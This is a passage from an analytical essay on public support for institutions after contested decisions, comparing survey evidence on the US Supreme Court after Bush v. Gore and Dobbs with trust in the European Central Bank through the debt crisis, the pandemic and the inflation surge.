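Other researchers used questions about confidence, approval or performance and found that Republicans and Democrats had moved sharply apart. The largest source is the National Annenberg Election Study, which interviewed about 59,000 people between December 1999 and January 2001, with new respondents each day. Its interviewers asked how confident people were that the Court would deal fairly with the election and, from 13 December, that it had done so. They also asked about confidence in the judicial branch as a whole, which comes closer to diffuse support. Howard Kritzer happened to be running a survey during the recount and asked people to rate the Court's work from 1 to 10. Jeffrey Yates and Andrew Whitford compared support for the Court before and after the ruling. Persily and colleagues bring these results together.

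| Measure, before and after the ruling | Republicans | Democrats | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great deal" of confidence in the Court's fairness over the election (Annenberg) | 39% → 53% | 36% → 14% | 36% → 32% |
| Support for the Court (Yates and Whitford) | 60% → 80% | 70% → 42% | up about 3% |
| Rating of the Court's work (Kritzer) | up 13.1% | down 17.5% | almost no change |
| "Great deal" of confidence in the judicial branch (Annenberg) | 22% → 25% (conservatives) | 25% → 17% (liberals) | 23% → 21% |

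This is partisan sorting, which the national averages mostly conceal. Kritzer found no clear relation between party and ratings of the Court before the ruling, but an obvious one afterwards. The reaction was smaller, though still present, on the Annenberg question about the judicial branch, as we would expect if loyalty is harder to shake than approval. Some of that smaller reaction may have been a change in approval rather than loyalty, since questions about confidence measure both.

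African Americans reacted most strongly. The share with a great deal of confidence in the Court's fairness over the election fell from 29% to 6%, and the share with none rose from 10% to 35%. The share with a great deal of confidence in the judicial branch as a whole fell from 19% to 9%. These results are hard to reconcile with Gibson and colleagues' finding that African Americans' loyalty barely changed, but the two surveys probably measured at least partly different things.

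The gap between the parties did not last long. Persily and colleagues conclude that the Court regained its earlier standing within a year, and possibly much sooner. Mate and Wright found in Annenberg's 2004 survey that the ruling's effect on confidence in the judiciary had "all but disappeared", and that Democrats and liberals were more supportive than before the ruling.

That recovery fits values-based regeneration, but it also fits a running tally. In 2003 the Court struck down laws against gay sex and allowed universities to consider race in admissions, and both decisions pleased liberals. Democrats' support for the Court may have recovered with time or because they liked these decisions.

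The temporary rise in the Court's support is a better hint of a baseline. Gibson (2007), in *The Legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court in a Polarized Polity*, found that trust in the Court rose from 63.5% in 1995 to 78% in 2001 and was back at its 1995 level by 2005. He thought 2001 was the unusual year.

Opinions of the ruling itself hardly softened. When Persily and colleagues surveyed 1,027 people in June 2010, 34% called it fair, 35% called it unfair and 28% didn't remember. Among strong Republicans, 79% called it fair, compared with 7% of strong Democrats. People can evidently regain confidence in a court even if they still object to the decision that made them lose it.

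### What a survey after the ruling can show

A survey taken only after a ruling can't show whether the ruling reduced loyalty to the court. Suppose it finds that 60 people in a hundred are loyal to the court and think the ruling fair, while the other 40 are not loyal and think it unfair. Perhaps the same 60 were loyal beforehand and gave the court the benefit of the doubt, in which case the ruling didn't reduce loyalty. Or perhaps all 100 were loyal beforehand, and 40 stopped being loyal because they thought the ruling unfair.

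Gibson and colleagues used two-stage least squares to try to separate the two directions of influence. This statistical method requires a variable that affects one attitude and can affect the other only through the first. For example, liking Bush would make someone judge the ruling more kindly. A researcher could use it to estimate how that judgment affects loyalty to the Court, but only by assuming that liking Bush does not otherwise affect loyalty. Data from a single survey cannot prove such an assumption.

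Their comparison with earlier surveys doesn't depend on that assumption, but the previous survey was several years old. If loyalty had risen by 10 points by November 2000 and the ruling had then lowered it by 10, they would have found no change. Even the Annenberg comparison may start too late. Henry Brady found that Democrats' feelings towards the Court had cooled by about 7.5 points on a 100-point scale in the first twelve days of December, when the Court was already involved in the dispute but had not yet issued its final ruling.

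Price and Romantan came closer to what is needed by interviewing the same people in August, early December and February. Confidence in the Court had little to do with ideology in August, but by February it was related to both ideology and party. This is good evidence that the dispute changed people's confidence in the Court, but not that it changed their diffuse support.

An experiment can also avoid the problem, because random assignment makes the groups about equally loyal at the start. In a 2001 poll of Georgia residents, Nicholson and Howard varied how they described the ruling. Describing it as partisan lowered specific support but not diffuse support, while describing it as ending the election lowered diffuse support as well. So the way the ruling was described could lower loyalty, at least for the length of an interview.

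The same difficulty affects the evidence from 1937. Badas's correlation may mean that people who liked the New Deal turned against the Court for blocking it. It may also mean that people who were loyal to the Court accepted its view that New Deal laws were unconstitutional, and so liked those laws less. Pollsters had not measured loyalty to the Court before the conflict began, so nobody can check which attitude influenced the other.

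### One shock or many

The evidence from 2000 shows that a court can get through one very divisive decision without a large, lasting loss of support. But in the weeks before the ruling, Democrats had almost as much confidence in the Court's fairness as Republicans did, so they had goodwill to draw on when they lost.

A court that has already disappointed the same people several times may not get the same benefit of the doubt. If loyalty makes people judge decisions kindly, each loss of loyalty will make them judge the next decision more harshly, and losses could accelerate. But a court has less support left to lose when few of the people who dislike its decisions are still loyal to it. We cannot tell from the two cases which effect is stronger.

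The conflict of 1937 comes closer to a test of repeated shocks, since the Court had been striking down New Deal laws for about two years. By March of that year, 47% of Americans with an opinion were willing to let Roosevelt add justices. The Court then began to uphold his laws, which ended the series of shocks.

Gibson said in a 2022 WashU interview, *Post-Dobbs, Supreme Court's legitimacy at risk*, that liberals had won nearly half the time before 2020, which gave nearly everyone a reason to stay loyal to the Court. "Losing, by itself, is not the problem," he said. "Sustained losing is." Democrats who lost *Bush v. Gore* in December 2000 had won other cases before it and won important ones within three years.

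## The abortion ruling of 2022 and the US Supreme Court's support since

On 24 June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. Five of the nine justices went further and overturned *Roe v. Wade*, leaving each state free to ban abortion altogether. A draft of the opinion had leaked in early May, so the result surprised few people who followed the news.

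*Dobbs* is the hardest test so far of the idea that loyalty protects a court from anger about its decisions. It took away a right that American women had had for almost 50 years, and it came from a conservative majority that was likely to last. *Bush v. Gore*, by contrast, settled one election, and Democrats won important cases soon afterwards. In *Losing Legitimacy* (2024), Gibson argues that *Dobbs* challenges positivity theory because so many people disliked the ruling so intensely. He found that it had considerably reduced the Court's support, perhaps to an unprecedented degree, because many people's views on abortion are moral convictions and because the Court had moved a long way to the right since 2020. He thought the Court's legitimacy might be at greater risk than at any time since Roosevelt's attack on it in the 1930s.

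### Gibson's five surveys

To see whether the damage lasted, Gibson compared five national surveys that included the three statements about abolishing the Court, removing its justices and making it less independent. The simplest summary is the share of people who didn't support the Court in any of their three answers.

| Survey | No supportive answer |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5% |
| December 2020 | 31.4% |
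| March 2021 | 25.5% |
| July 2022 | 45.0% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% |

The share rose by almost 20 points between March 2021 and July 2022, but March 2021 was an unusually good month for the Court. The average of the first three surveys, 29.5%, is a fairer starting point, and the rise from there was 15.5 points.

By February 2023 the share had fallen by 4.3 points, but Gibson concludes that the loss had persisted. Average support was still significantly lower than in July 2020, and the change since July 2022 was small enough that it could have been chance. If the improvement was real, the Court recovered 28% of the loss in seven months, a fairly quick rate of about 0.4 a year. The two surveys are therefore compatible both with no recovery and with one that would reverse most of the loss by 2025.

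Support for the Court stayed low, but it became less closely related to people's opinions of *Dobbs*. In July 2022, the two were closely related among people who had heard a lot about the ruling. Gibson's estimate of how much awareness strengthened that relationship fell from 0.43 in 2022 to 0.15 in 2023. By then, among the best-informed people, those who most approved of the ruling scored 0.23 higher on his 0-to-1 scale of support than those who most disapproved. Among the least informed, there was no clear difference. Once he controlled for party and ideology, the relationship was no longer statistically significant even among the well informed.

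He had found a similar figure, 0.18, for Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the Court in 2020, so by 2023 *Dobbs* looked more like an ordinary controversy. In 2022, people who saw abortion as a moral question had judged the Court largely by their views on abortion. By 2023 that connection had almost vanished, though opinion on abortion had hardly changed.

Even so, the damage may have lasted. If people keep a running tally, someone who no longer thinks about *Dobbs* may still believe the justices can't be trusted.

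Gibson also looked for signs that democratic values were rebuilding support. In the 2023 survey, adding three measures of these values (support for the rule of law, open-mindedness and a preference for liberty) raised the explained share of the variation in loyalty from 26% to 44%. Similar measures had added only 10 points in July 2020. The link between values and loyalty was therefore at least as strong as before the ruling, as expected if values rebuild support once a controversy dies down. But nobody measured the link in the summer of 2022, when this theory implies it should have weakened. A strong link also doesn't show that support is returning. If everyone's support had dropped by the same amount, people with strong democratic values would still be the most loyal and the correlation would be unchanged.

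### A loss among Democrats

Davis and Hitt followed the Court's diffuse support for longer, using six statements that include Gibson's three or close variants. Their data come from surveys between 2012 and 2016, one in September 2020, a panel questioned six times between May 2022 and April 2024, and two surveys in late 2024.

Nearly all of the lasting decline was among Democrats. On a scale from 0 to 1, their support fell by 0.13 between September 2020 and May 2022, just after the leak. It fell by another 0.07 after the ruling, recovered slightly and then stayed low until the end of 2024. Republicans' support did not change significantly after the ruling, and by late 2024 it was close to its level in the early 2010s.

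This counts against the hopeful reading of Gibson's surveys. With a recovery rate of 0.4, Democrats should have regained about 70% of their lost support for the Court in the two and a half years after *Dobbs*, unless new rulings kept lowering their support.

About three-quarters of the Democrats in the panel became less supportive of the Court between May 2022 and April 2024, but so did about three-quarters of the Republicans, mostly by modest amounts. If people simply rewarded the Court for helping their party, Republicans should have become more supportive.

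Levendusky, Patterson, Margolis and colleagues (2024) used eight waves of panel interviews and 18 national surveys covering two decades in *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?* They found that the parties differed little in the earlier years but were clearly divided in 2022 and 2023 on whether they liked the Court, trusted it, thought it legitimate and wanted to reform it. They also report that knowledge of the Court and commitment to democratic values used to protect its standing but no longer do. This seems to contradict Gibson's finding that values and loyalty were closely linked in 2023. Both could be right if Democrats with strong democratic values lost loyalty to the Court but remained more loyal than other Democrats.

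Democrats and Republicans had disagreed about the Court before. Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of the Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026) shows that 61% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans (both including independents who lean towards the party) had a favourable opinion of it in July 2015, just after it had legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. By August 2019 the shares were 57% and 85%. In August 2022 the gap was 45 points, and this time loyalty to the Court had also divided along party lines.

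Researchers disagree about how much party itself matters. Gibson found no link between party and loyalty in 2022 or 2023 after controlling for people's other attitudes. Davis and Hitt found a link in every survey they analysed and argue that studies like his understate it. Party affects loyalty mostly through people's opinions of the Court, so comparing only Democrats and Republicans who share the same opinions misses most of its influence.

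In their account, loyalty falls when the same side keeps losing, and Democrats had reasons to feel unfairly treated well before *Dobbs*. In 2016 the Senate's Republican majority refused to consider President Obama's nominee for a vacant seat, which Donald Trump then filled. In 2020 Senate Republicans confirmed Barrett shortly before a presidential election. In 2024 the Court's Republican appointees gave presidents immunity from prosecution for official acts, over the dissent of every Democratic appointee.

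### How much of the loss came before the ruling

Much of the Court's loss of support came before *Dobbs*. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats with a favourable opinion of the Court fell from 67% in August 2020 to 46% in January 2022 and 28% in August 2022, so more than half of the fall came before the draft opinion leaked. In September 2021, the Court allowed a Texas law against most abortions to take effect. Gallup (2021) found that month that trust in the federal judiciary had dropped from 67% to 54% in a year. CNN's *Trust in the Supreme Court is at a record low* (2022) reported that it was 47% a year later, after *Dobbs*, so 13 of the 20 points were lost before the Court overturned *Roe*.

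The leak further reduced approval of the Court. Marquette University's *New Marquette Law School poll finds sharp national downturn in overall approval* (2022) reports 54% approval in March 2022 and 44% in May, before the justices ruled.

These are mostly measures of specific support or of trust, but diffuse support seems to have followed a similar path. About two-thirds of its drop among Democrats between September 2020 and June 2022 had occurred by May, although some of that was a response to the leak, and a different survey firm conducted the 2020 interviews. Gibson has no survey between March 2021 and July 2022, so the large rise in his figures covers the Texas order, the leak and the ruling.

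*Devolving Dobbs* (2025) reports 50 survey experiments, one in each state, on how a ruling about abortion rights would affect opinion of the state's own supreme court. The rulings changed people's evaluations of the court but not their loyalty to it. If the moral weight of abortion were enough to destroy loyalty, a disliked ruling should have reduced loyalty to these courts too. The results fit the view that a series of losses hurt the US Supreme Court more than the subject of abortion did. But an experiment cannot reproduce months of news about a real decision, and the results do not show that any state court has actually lost specific support.

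Some of the decline may be specific to certain groups. *Race and Allegiance to the U.S. Supreme Court* (2026) describes "withering institutional support" among Black Americans since *Dobbs*. Gibson and his co-authors had found little if any loss of loyalty among African Americans in early 2001, after *Bush v. Gore*. Most Black voters support Democrats, so the change could be part of the wider partisan pattern.

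### A partial recovery by 2025

Most polls since 2022 have measured approval, trust or confidence, which are indirect indicators of loyalty. They suggest the Court's standing improved somewhat until 2025 and then fell again. AP-NORC's *Confidence in the Supreme Court is increasing, but so are concerns over its power* (2025) reports that 67% of Americans had at least some confidence in the Court in July 2025, up from 56% just after *Dobbs*. Approval in Marquette Law School's polls was 38% in July 2022 and then mostly between 40% and 47%, with a dip to 39% in 2024, before reaching 54% in March 2025.

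The picture was much less encouraging among Democrats. Gallup (2025) found that only 23% of them trusted the federal judiciary that September, two points lower than in 2022. The figure was 23% again a year later. Lotz (2026) reports in *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS* that national trust in the judiciary reached a new low at that time.

| Measure | 2020 | 2022, after *Dobbs* | 2025 | 2026 |
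|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a favourable opinion of the Court (Pew Research Center) | 67% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| Republicans with a favourable opinion of the Court (Pew Research Center) | 75% | 73% | 71% | 69% |
| Democrats with at least some confidence in the Court (AP-NORC) | 79% | 35% | 43% | no figure |
| Republicans with at least some confidence in the Court (AP-NORC) | 95% | 82% | 90% | no figure |
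| Democrats who trust the federal judiciary (Gallup, Lotz) | 58% | 25% | 23% | 23% |

Even on the most favourable measure, Democrats' confidence in the Court recovered slowly. In AP-NORC's polls it rose by 8 points over three years after falling by 44, a recovery rate of between 0.06 and 0.07 a year. This measure is also lenient, because the total includes people with "only some" confidence.

Republicans' confidence also fell in 2022, by 13 points, and had recovered 8 of those points by 2025. It is hard to say why they would have lost confidence in the Court just as it delivered a long-standing goal of their party. In Pew's polls, their opinion of the Court became more favourable over the same period, so the dip may not have been real.

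The high point of March 2025 was partly due to a brief rise in approval among Democrats. Conway puts their approval at 19% at the start of that year, 31% in March and May, and 18% in July. Trump had just returned to office, and Democrats may have hoped that the Court would restrain him. In late June, it instead limited the power of federal judges to block a president's policies nationwide. The share of Democrats who thought the Court had too much power rose from 34% in April to 56% in July, according to AP-NORC.

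Since 2020, favourable opinions of the Court have fallen by 42 points among Democrats and by 6 among Republicans. A more general loss of trust might also explain the Court's poor ratings, but it should affect both parties. Ilya Shapiro argues for this explanation in City Journal's *Don't Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls* (2026), pointing out that Americans still generally support the Court's rulings while losing confidence in institutions of every kind.

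### Republicans and the tariff ruling

In 2026 some Republicans turned against the Court as well. Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) reports that their approval fell from 79% in September 2025 to 58% in July 2026, which lowered national approval to 33%. In February the Court had ruled that Trump could not use an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs. In June it struck down his order limiting birthright citizenship and refused to let him immediately remove a member of the Federal Reserve's board. Gallup suggests that Republicans gave these defeats more weight than the Court's rulings in Trump's favour.

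Other pollsters found a much smaller fall. In Marquette's polls, Republicans' approval of the Court fell from 81% to 74% over the same months. In Pew's, the share of Republicans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 71% to 69% between August 2025 and July 2026. Gallup's starting figure was close to a record high for Republicans, and the 58% it fell to is near their average since 2000, so part of the drop may be a return to normal.

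The tariff ruling probably explains little of it. In Marquette's polls, Republican approval was 74% in November 2025, 78% in January, a month before the ruling, 70% in April and 76% in May. If the ruling caused the April dip, most of its effect was gone by May. Each poll includes only a few hundred Republicans, so movements of this size may be chance.

In the Marquette Law School Poll for July 2026, only 39% of Republicans favoured the tariff decision, so many had a reason to be annoyed. But approval of the Court's work was 74% both among Republicans who thought it rarely or never ruled for Trump and among those who thought it usually did. Approval was 82% among Republicans who approved of Trump and 43% among those who did not. If anger on Trump's behalf had caused the fall, we would expect his supporters to like the Court less than other Republicans did. It seems more likely that some Republicans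 became unhappy with Trump and the Court together, although a single survey can't establish that.

Trump's criticism may yet affect Republican approval of the Court more than the rulings did. Lotz reports that in September 2026 Trump attacked the justices for rejecting his tariffs, his citizenship policy and his changes to postal voting, and complained that they were no longer the people he had interviewed for the job. Republican approval in Marquette's poll that month was 71%, three points lower than in July.

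### What the loss has cost the Court

So far the Court has lost approval and loyalty but no formal power. Congress has not added justices or limited their terms, though both ideas are popular. Support for fixed terms rose from 72% in November 2021 to 83% in October 2024, according to Marquette Law School (2024), and was 79% in September 2026. *Two-thirds of Americans want term limits for Supreme Court justices* (Morris, 2026) reports a lower figure from another pollster. Most of this support existed before *Dobbs*, so the ruling can have added at most about 10 points.

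Enlarging the Court would be a more hostile step. Common Dreams' *Majority Backs Expanded SCOTUS Amid 'Extreme Decisions and Flagrant Ethical Abuses'* reported that 54% of Americans favoured it in the autumn of 2023. The share was almost the same three years later. Gallup never found a majority for Roosevelt's plan in the 1930s, although people then were judging a particular president's proposal. Davis and Hitt found that both approval and loyalty affect whether people want to change the Court in these ways. They think the Court probably has enough support left to stave off reform.

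The Court's approval fell to 44% in November 2025, the lowest in a year, but Marquette Law School (2025) found that a large majority of Americans still said the president must obey its rulings.

Elections may be different. The political scientists Brandon Bartels and Eric Kramon concluded in 2025 that the Court could not persuade enough of the public to accept its election rulings, "especially in the moments it mattered most". Davis and Hitt quote this as evidence of how far the Court's standing has fallen. This is more serious than low approval, because a reservoir of support matters mainly for getting losers to accept decisions they dislike, and a country most needs them to do so after a disputed election. In 2000, Gore conceded the day after the Court ruled against him, and Democrats' confidence in the Court later recovered. If the Court decided an election today, it would do so with about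 a quarter of Democrats viewing it favourably, compared with about 60% just after *Bush v. Gore*.

### Which account fits best

Positivity theory fits the evidence worst. Few rulings have received more attention than *Dobbs*, but seeing the Court at work did not stop Democrats from losing loyalty to it, and the loss lasted at least two and a half years.

Values-based regeneration fits this record only if Democrats' support does tend to recover but new disappointments keep cancelling the gains. If the baseline for Democrats' favourable opinion of the Court is Pew's 2020 figure of 67% and the recovery rate is 0.2, new decisions must lower it by more than 8 points a year to hold it at 25%. That seems a lot when three-quarters of Democrats already lack a favourable opinion. With a recovery rate of 0.05, about 2 points a year would be enough, but the Court would then need more than 13 years without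 new losses to regain half of what it has lost.

Approval, at least, can recover faster. In Gallup's polling, Republicans' approval of the Court fell to 18% in 2015, after it legalised same-sex marriage and upheld a central part of Obama's health-care law. Yet their loyalty seems to have held up, as the idea of a reservoir would predict. In Davis and Hitt's surveys, the two parties' diffuse support differed only slightly that July, and a year later there was no detectable difference. The share of Republicans with a favourable opinion of the Court then rose from 33% in July 2015 to 51% in August 2016 and 85% in 2019. The rise to 51% came while Obama was still president, and the rest came as Trump was appointing justices.

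A running tally of rulings explains why Democrats' support for the Court stayed down, but not why it is still so far below Republicans'. In the July 2026 Marquette Law School Poll, most Democrats favoured seven of the 13 decisions and most Republicans favoured nine, but 22% of Democrats approved of the Court's work, compared with 74% of Republicans. Although 92% of Democrats favoured the tariff decision, their approval of the Court was 17% in the last poll before it and 19% in the first poll after. Many people had probably not noticed the decisions they would have liked. Only 40% of Americans had heard a lot about the birthright citizenship ruling, whereas 77% of Democrats thought the Court ruled for Trump often or fairly often.

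Partisan sorting fits this evidence best, because people seem to judge the Court largely by which side they think it is on. The explanation needs adjusting, though, because Republicans gained much less loyalty than Democrats lost, so the Court's overall support fell. Democrats' baseline loyalty may also have fallen. Nobody can yet tell whether their loyalty would return under better conditions, because since 2020 they have had neither a long period without new defeats nor a Court majority they trust.

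## The European Central Bank through the debt crisis, the pandemic and inflation

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, is a better case for studying how trust recovers than the US Supreme Court. Trust in the ECB collapsed during the debt crisis that began in 2010, when several governments could no longer afford to borrow, but calmer years followed.

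Voters cannot remove the people who run the ECB, and only a treaty change or a ruling by one of Europe's highest courts could overrule them. Rehm and Ulrich (2025), in *The End Justifies the Means?*, argue that the Bank therefore depends on public trust to avoid popular resistance. Trust also discourages politicians from interfering. Ehrmann's research review, *Trust in central banks*, reports that national politicians are more likely to press the ECB for looser policy when their public distrusts it. In 1974 Helmut Schmidt, soon to be West German chancellor, warned his party against a public fight with the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, because "public opinion would not stand on our side".

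Most of the evidence comes from Eurobarometer, a survey that the European Commission normally runs twice a year, with about 1,000 new respondents in most countries. Respondents say whether they tend to trust the ECB or tend not to. Researchers often subtract the share who distrust it from the share who trust it to get *net trust*, so 53% trusting and 37% distrusting gives +16. If ten people in a hundred switch from trust to distrust, net trust falls by 20 points, which makes changes look large. The question doesn't mention price stability, the Bank's main task, so the answers may partly reflect a general feeling about Europe.

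### Net trust since 1999

Roth, Gros and Nowak-Lehmann (2014), in *Crisis and Citizens' Trust in the European Central Bank*, tracked net trust in the ECB across the first 12 countries to adopt the euro. Net trust averaged +25 from 1999 to spring 2008, dropped below zero for a few months in early 2009, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and then recovered. A longer fall began in May 2010. From November 2011 more people distrusted the ECB than trusted it, and a year later net trust was −16.

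Until May 2010, opinion in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, the four countries the crisis hit hardest, moved in step with opinion elsewhere, but it then fell much further. The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) reports the level of trust this spring.

| Net trust in the ECB | Spring 2008 | November 2012 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | +29 | −16 | +16 |
| Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain together | +34 | −50 | about +5 |
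| The other eight early members | +27 | −7 | about +20 |
| Spain | about +40 | −58 | −1 |
| Greece | about +1 | −64 | −42 |

(The euro-area figure covers 12 countries in the first two columns and all 21 current members in the third. The two group figures for 2026 are averages that weight each country by its population.)

In more than 13 years the euro area has regained 32 of the 45 points it lost. With spring 2008 as the baseline, the recovery rate was about 0.09 a year. Rehm and Ulrich date the recovery from 2014, so the true low point may have come after November 2012, in which case the rate was somewhat higher.

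Recovery looks quicker when measured by the share of people who both favour the euro and trust the ECB. *The reputation of the euro and the European Central Bank* (Bergbauer, Hernborg and colleagues, 2020) finds that this share was back at its pre-crisis level by 2017 or 2018. Both results can be right, because fewer people now say they have no opinion. If some people who previously had no opinion come to trust the Bank and others come to distrust it, the share who trust it can recover fully while net trust stays down.

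The average for the four worst-hit countries hides very different recoveries. Net trust is now +66 in Portugal and +36 in Ireland, both higher than the four countries' combined figure before the crisis. Spain has regained a little over half of the trust it lost, and Greece about a third.

### Unemployment and the fall in trust

To explain the fall, Roth and colleagues compared net trust with unemployment, inflation and economic growth, using 305 observations from the 12 countries between 1999 and 2012. They looked at changes within each country, so lasting differences between countries, such as Finland and Greece, could not affect the result. Unemployment made no clear difference to trust before the crisis, but during it each additional percentage point went with a fall of 5.5 points in net trust.

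| Spring 2008 to November 2012 | Rise in unemployment (points) | Fall in net trust (points) | Fall implied by 5.5 points for each point of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 16.6 | 98 | 91 |
| Greece | 17.5 | 65 | 96 |
| Ireland | 10.0 | 67 | 55 |
| Portugal | 7.5 | 52 | 41 |

Trust in the ECB fell less in Greece than unemployment there would imply, probably because it started lower. By the end of 2012 only 17% of Greeks still trusted the ECB.

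Unemployment explains much less of the fall in trust outside the four countries. When Roth and colleagues left those countries out, the estimated effect of unemployment fell to 2.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Yet net trust in the Bank fell by 34 points in the other eight countries, so something besides unemployment must have reduced it there.

Ehrmann, Soudan and Stracca (2012), in *Explaining EU Citizens' Trust in the ECB in Normal and Crisis Times*, found that the same factors that influenced trust in the ECB before the crisis could explain its fall during the crisis "rather well". The economy had deteriorated, people had lost trust in European institutions generally, and they associated the ECB with the banks' troubles.

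This counts against the idea that crisis decisions themselves lower trust, beyond the effect of the economy. Suppose that in normal times each extra point of unemployment lowers trust by 2 points, and unemployment then rises by 5 points. The old pattern predicts a 10-point fall. If trust actually falls by 25 points, something new must explain the other 15, and the Bank's emergency decisions would be an obvious candidate. If trust falls by 10 points, the old pattern already accounts for the fall and leaves little for those decisions to explain.

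However, Ehrmann and colleagues' data end in 2010, before the worst of the crisis. The strong relationship between unemployment and trust that Roth and colleagues found comes mostly from May 2011 onwards, so the old pattern may have broken down soon after 2010. Ehrmann and colleagues also treated lower trust in European institutions as one cause of the fall in trust in the ECB. If an ECB decision made people angry with Europe as a whole, this method would attribute some of the damage to Europe's general unpopularity rather than to the decision.

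### Whether contested decisions cost trust

The ECB upset people in different countries for different reasons. From 2010 it bought the bonds of heavily indebted governments, which lowered their borrowing costs. Jens Weidmann, then head of the Bundesbank, called such purchases "tantamount to financing governments by printing banknotes". In the countries that needed rescue loans, critics objected more to the Bank's role in the troika, the group it formed with the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund to oversee the spending cuts that lenders demanded.

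Rehm and Ulrich used 50 Eurobarometer surveys from 1999 to 2023 to test whether the bond purchases and the Bank's other unconventional policies had reduced trust in it. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a 1.4-point fall in the share of people who trusted the ECB, and each extra point of government debt relative to national income with a 0.3-point fall. Government borrowing costs, which the purchases were supposed to reduce, had no clear effect on trust. Inflation and borrowing costs together explained only 13% of the variation in trust within countries, but adding unemployment, debt, growth and the exchange rate raised this to 62%. Rehm and Ulrich conclude that people judge the Bank by how their national economy is doing, not by the tools the Bank uses.

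But their analysis includes inflation and borrowing costs, through which the purchases were meant to work, rather than the purchases themselves. A German who objected in principle to a central bank financing governments might have lost trust in the ECB whatever happened to borrowing costs, and the analysis could have missed this.

The timing is stronger evidence that the purchases did little lasting damage to trust. Trust recovered from 2014 while the ECB was buying bonds on a huge scale, and rose further during the pandemic, when it bought even more. According to Rehm and Ulrich, the purchases and other unconventional policies were especially controversial in Germany, the Netherlands and Austria, but in spring 2026 net trust there was +29, +52 and +25 respectively, all above the euro-area figure.

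Trust might still have recovered faster without the purchases. Bergbauer and colleagues found that after the financial crisis began, more Germans both favoured the euro and distrusted the ECB. They connect this with a public debate about the harm that the Bank's policies did to savers and pensioners. A cleaner test would compare people interviewed just before and just after an announcement. *One Policy, Many Publics* (Bremer and Baccaro, 2026) does this for the pandemic bond purchases, which the ECB announced unexpectedly in March 2020 during a survey in Germany and Italy. This design captures only the first reaction, though.

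The troika may have done more lasting harm. In spring 2026, 42% of Greeks trusted the European Parliament, which was not part of the troika, but only 28% trusted the Commission and 26% the ECB. In Cyprus, which also needed a rescue loan, 55% trusted the Parliament and 43% trusted each of the other two. If Greeks and Cypriots simply disliked the European Union (EU), or blamed all of it for their economic troubles, they should have distrusted the Parliament almost as much.

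The pattern is weak in Spain and Ireland, and in Portugal more people trust the ECB than the Parliament. People may have forgiven the troika where the economy later did well. More recent events could also explain part of the gap in Greece, where trust in the Commission had fallen by 6 points in the previous six months.

### The pandemic and the rise in prices

Trust in the ECB did not collapse with the economy during the pandemic. *The Evolution of Trust in Central Banks during the Covid Crisis* (Korsós and Baranyai, 2025) compared Eurobarometer surveys from 2018 and 2019 with surveys from August 2020 to June 2021. Among women, trust in the ECB rose from 45.5% to 47.6% and distrust from 37% to 38%. Among men, trust hardly changed and distrust rose by 2 percentage points. After controlling for people's circumstances and the state of the economy, Korsós and Baranyai concluded that the pandemic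 had reduced trust in institutions, but not in the central bank particularly.

*Trust in the ECB in turbulent times* (Van der Cruijsen and Samarina, 2021) used monthly surveys in six countries and found that people who had worked fewer hours because of the pandemic trusted the ECB less than people whose hours had not changed. The ECB did not decide on lockdowns, so if the lost hours lowered their trust, these people were blaming it for something it had not done.

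Inflation was a more direct test, because keeping prices stable is the Bank's job. After 2021, prices in many rich countries rose faster than they had for decades, and central banks missed their targets by a wide margin. Their forecasts had been badly wrong, and some had to raise interest rates sooner than they had indicated. Ehrmann writes that many central banks suffered a rapid, substantial and persistent loss of trust.

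Earlier studies had suggested that inflation hardly affected support for the ECB. *Who Supports the ECB?* (Farvaque, Hayat and Mihailov, 2016) found no significant effect of actual inflation between 1999 and 2015. But inflation was low for most of that period, so people had little reason to judge the Bank by it.

Using data that include the surge, Rehm and Ulrich estimate that each point by which inflation misses the 2% target lowers the share of people who trust the ECB by between 1.0 and 1.3 points. With inflation at 8%, roughly the euro area average in 2022, that share would fall by 6 to 8 points. The debt crisis lowered net trust by 45 points, equivalent to about 22 people in a hundred switching from trust to distrust. By this estimate, the inflation surge, the Bank's clearest failure at its own task, reduced trust by around a third as much as the debt crisis, for which it was only partly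 responsible.

In the euro area, net trust has been rising again, from +11 in autumn 2025 to +16 the following spring, although inflation had begun to climb. Inflation rose from 1.9% in February to 2.6% in March and 3.0% in April because war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices (ECB, 2026). Many people may not have noticed the increase by the time the interviews ended on 5 April, or they may have blamed it on the war.

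The surge also showed how trust can help an institution through a failure. Ehrmann cites research by Galati, Moessner and van Rooij, who found that people with high trust in the ECB raised their long-term inflation expectations much less than people with low trust. Workers who expect high inflation ask for higher wages, and firms that expect it raise their prices, which makes inflation harder to reduce. A highly trusted central bank can therefore correct its mistakes more easily, and perhaps regain lost trust sooner.

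### The euro and the Bank

Support for the euro has remained much higher than trust in the ECB. In spring 2026, a record 82% of people in the euro area supported the currency, according to The London Weekly's *European confidence hits record highs amid global instability, new poll reveals* (2026). Since 53% trusted the ECB, at least 29% supported the euro without saying they trusted the Bank.

The gap between support for the euro and trust in the ECB widened during the debt crisis. Large majorities continued to favour the euro, while trust in the ECB fell steeply. Bergbauer and colleagues, who all worked at the ECB, attribute the gap to support for the euro depending mainly on values, such as feeling European and believing in European integration, while trust in the ECB depends mainly on whether people are satisfied with the EU's performance and optimistic about the economy.

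In Easton's terms, support for the euro looks more like diffuse support, and trust in the ECB more like specific support. People could be angry with the ECB without rejecting the euro, but very few people trust the ECB and oppose the euro.

Support for the euro is tied to performance as well as values. Bergbauer and colleagues found that people who thought the EU had failed to protect citizens, or to share the burden of the crisis fairly, were less supportive of the euro. Some people may also want to keep the currency because they fear for their savings if their country leaves it. In a poll, their support would look the same as that of people who feel European.

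The euro's popularity gives the ECB some protection, because a shared currency needs a central bank. But that popularity would do little to stop governments from making the Bank less independent while keeping the euro.

### Borrowed support

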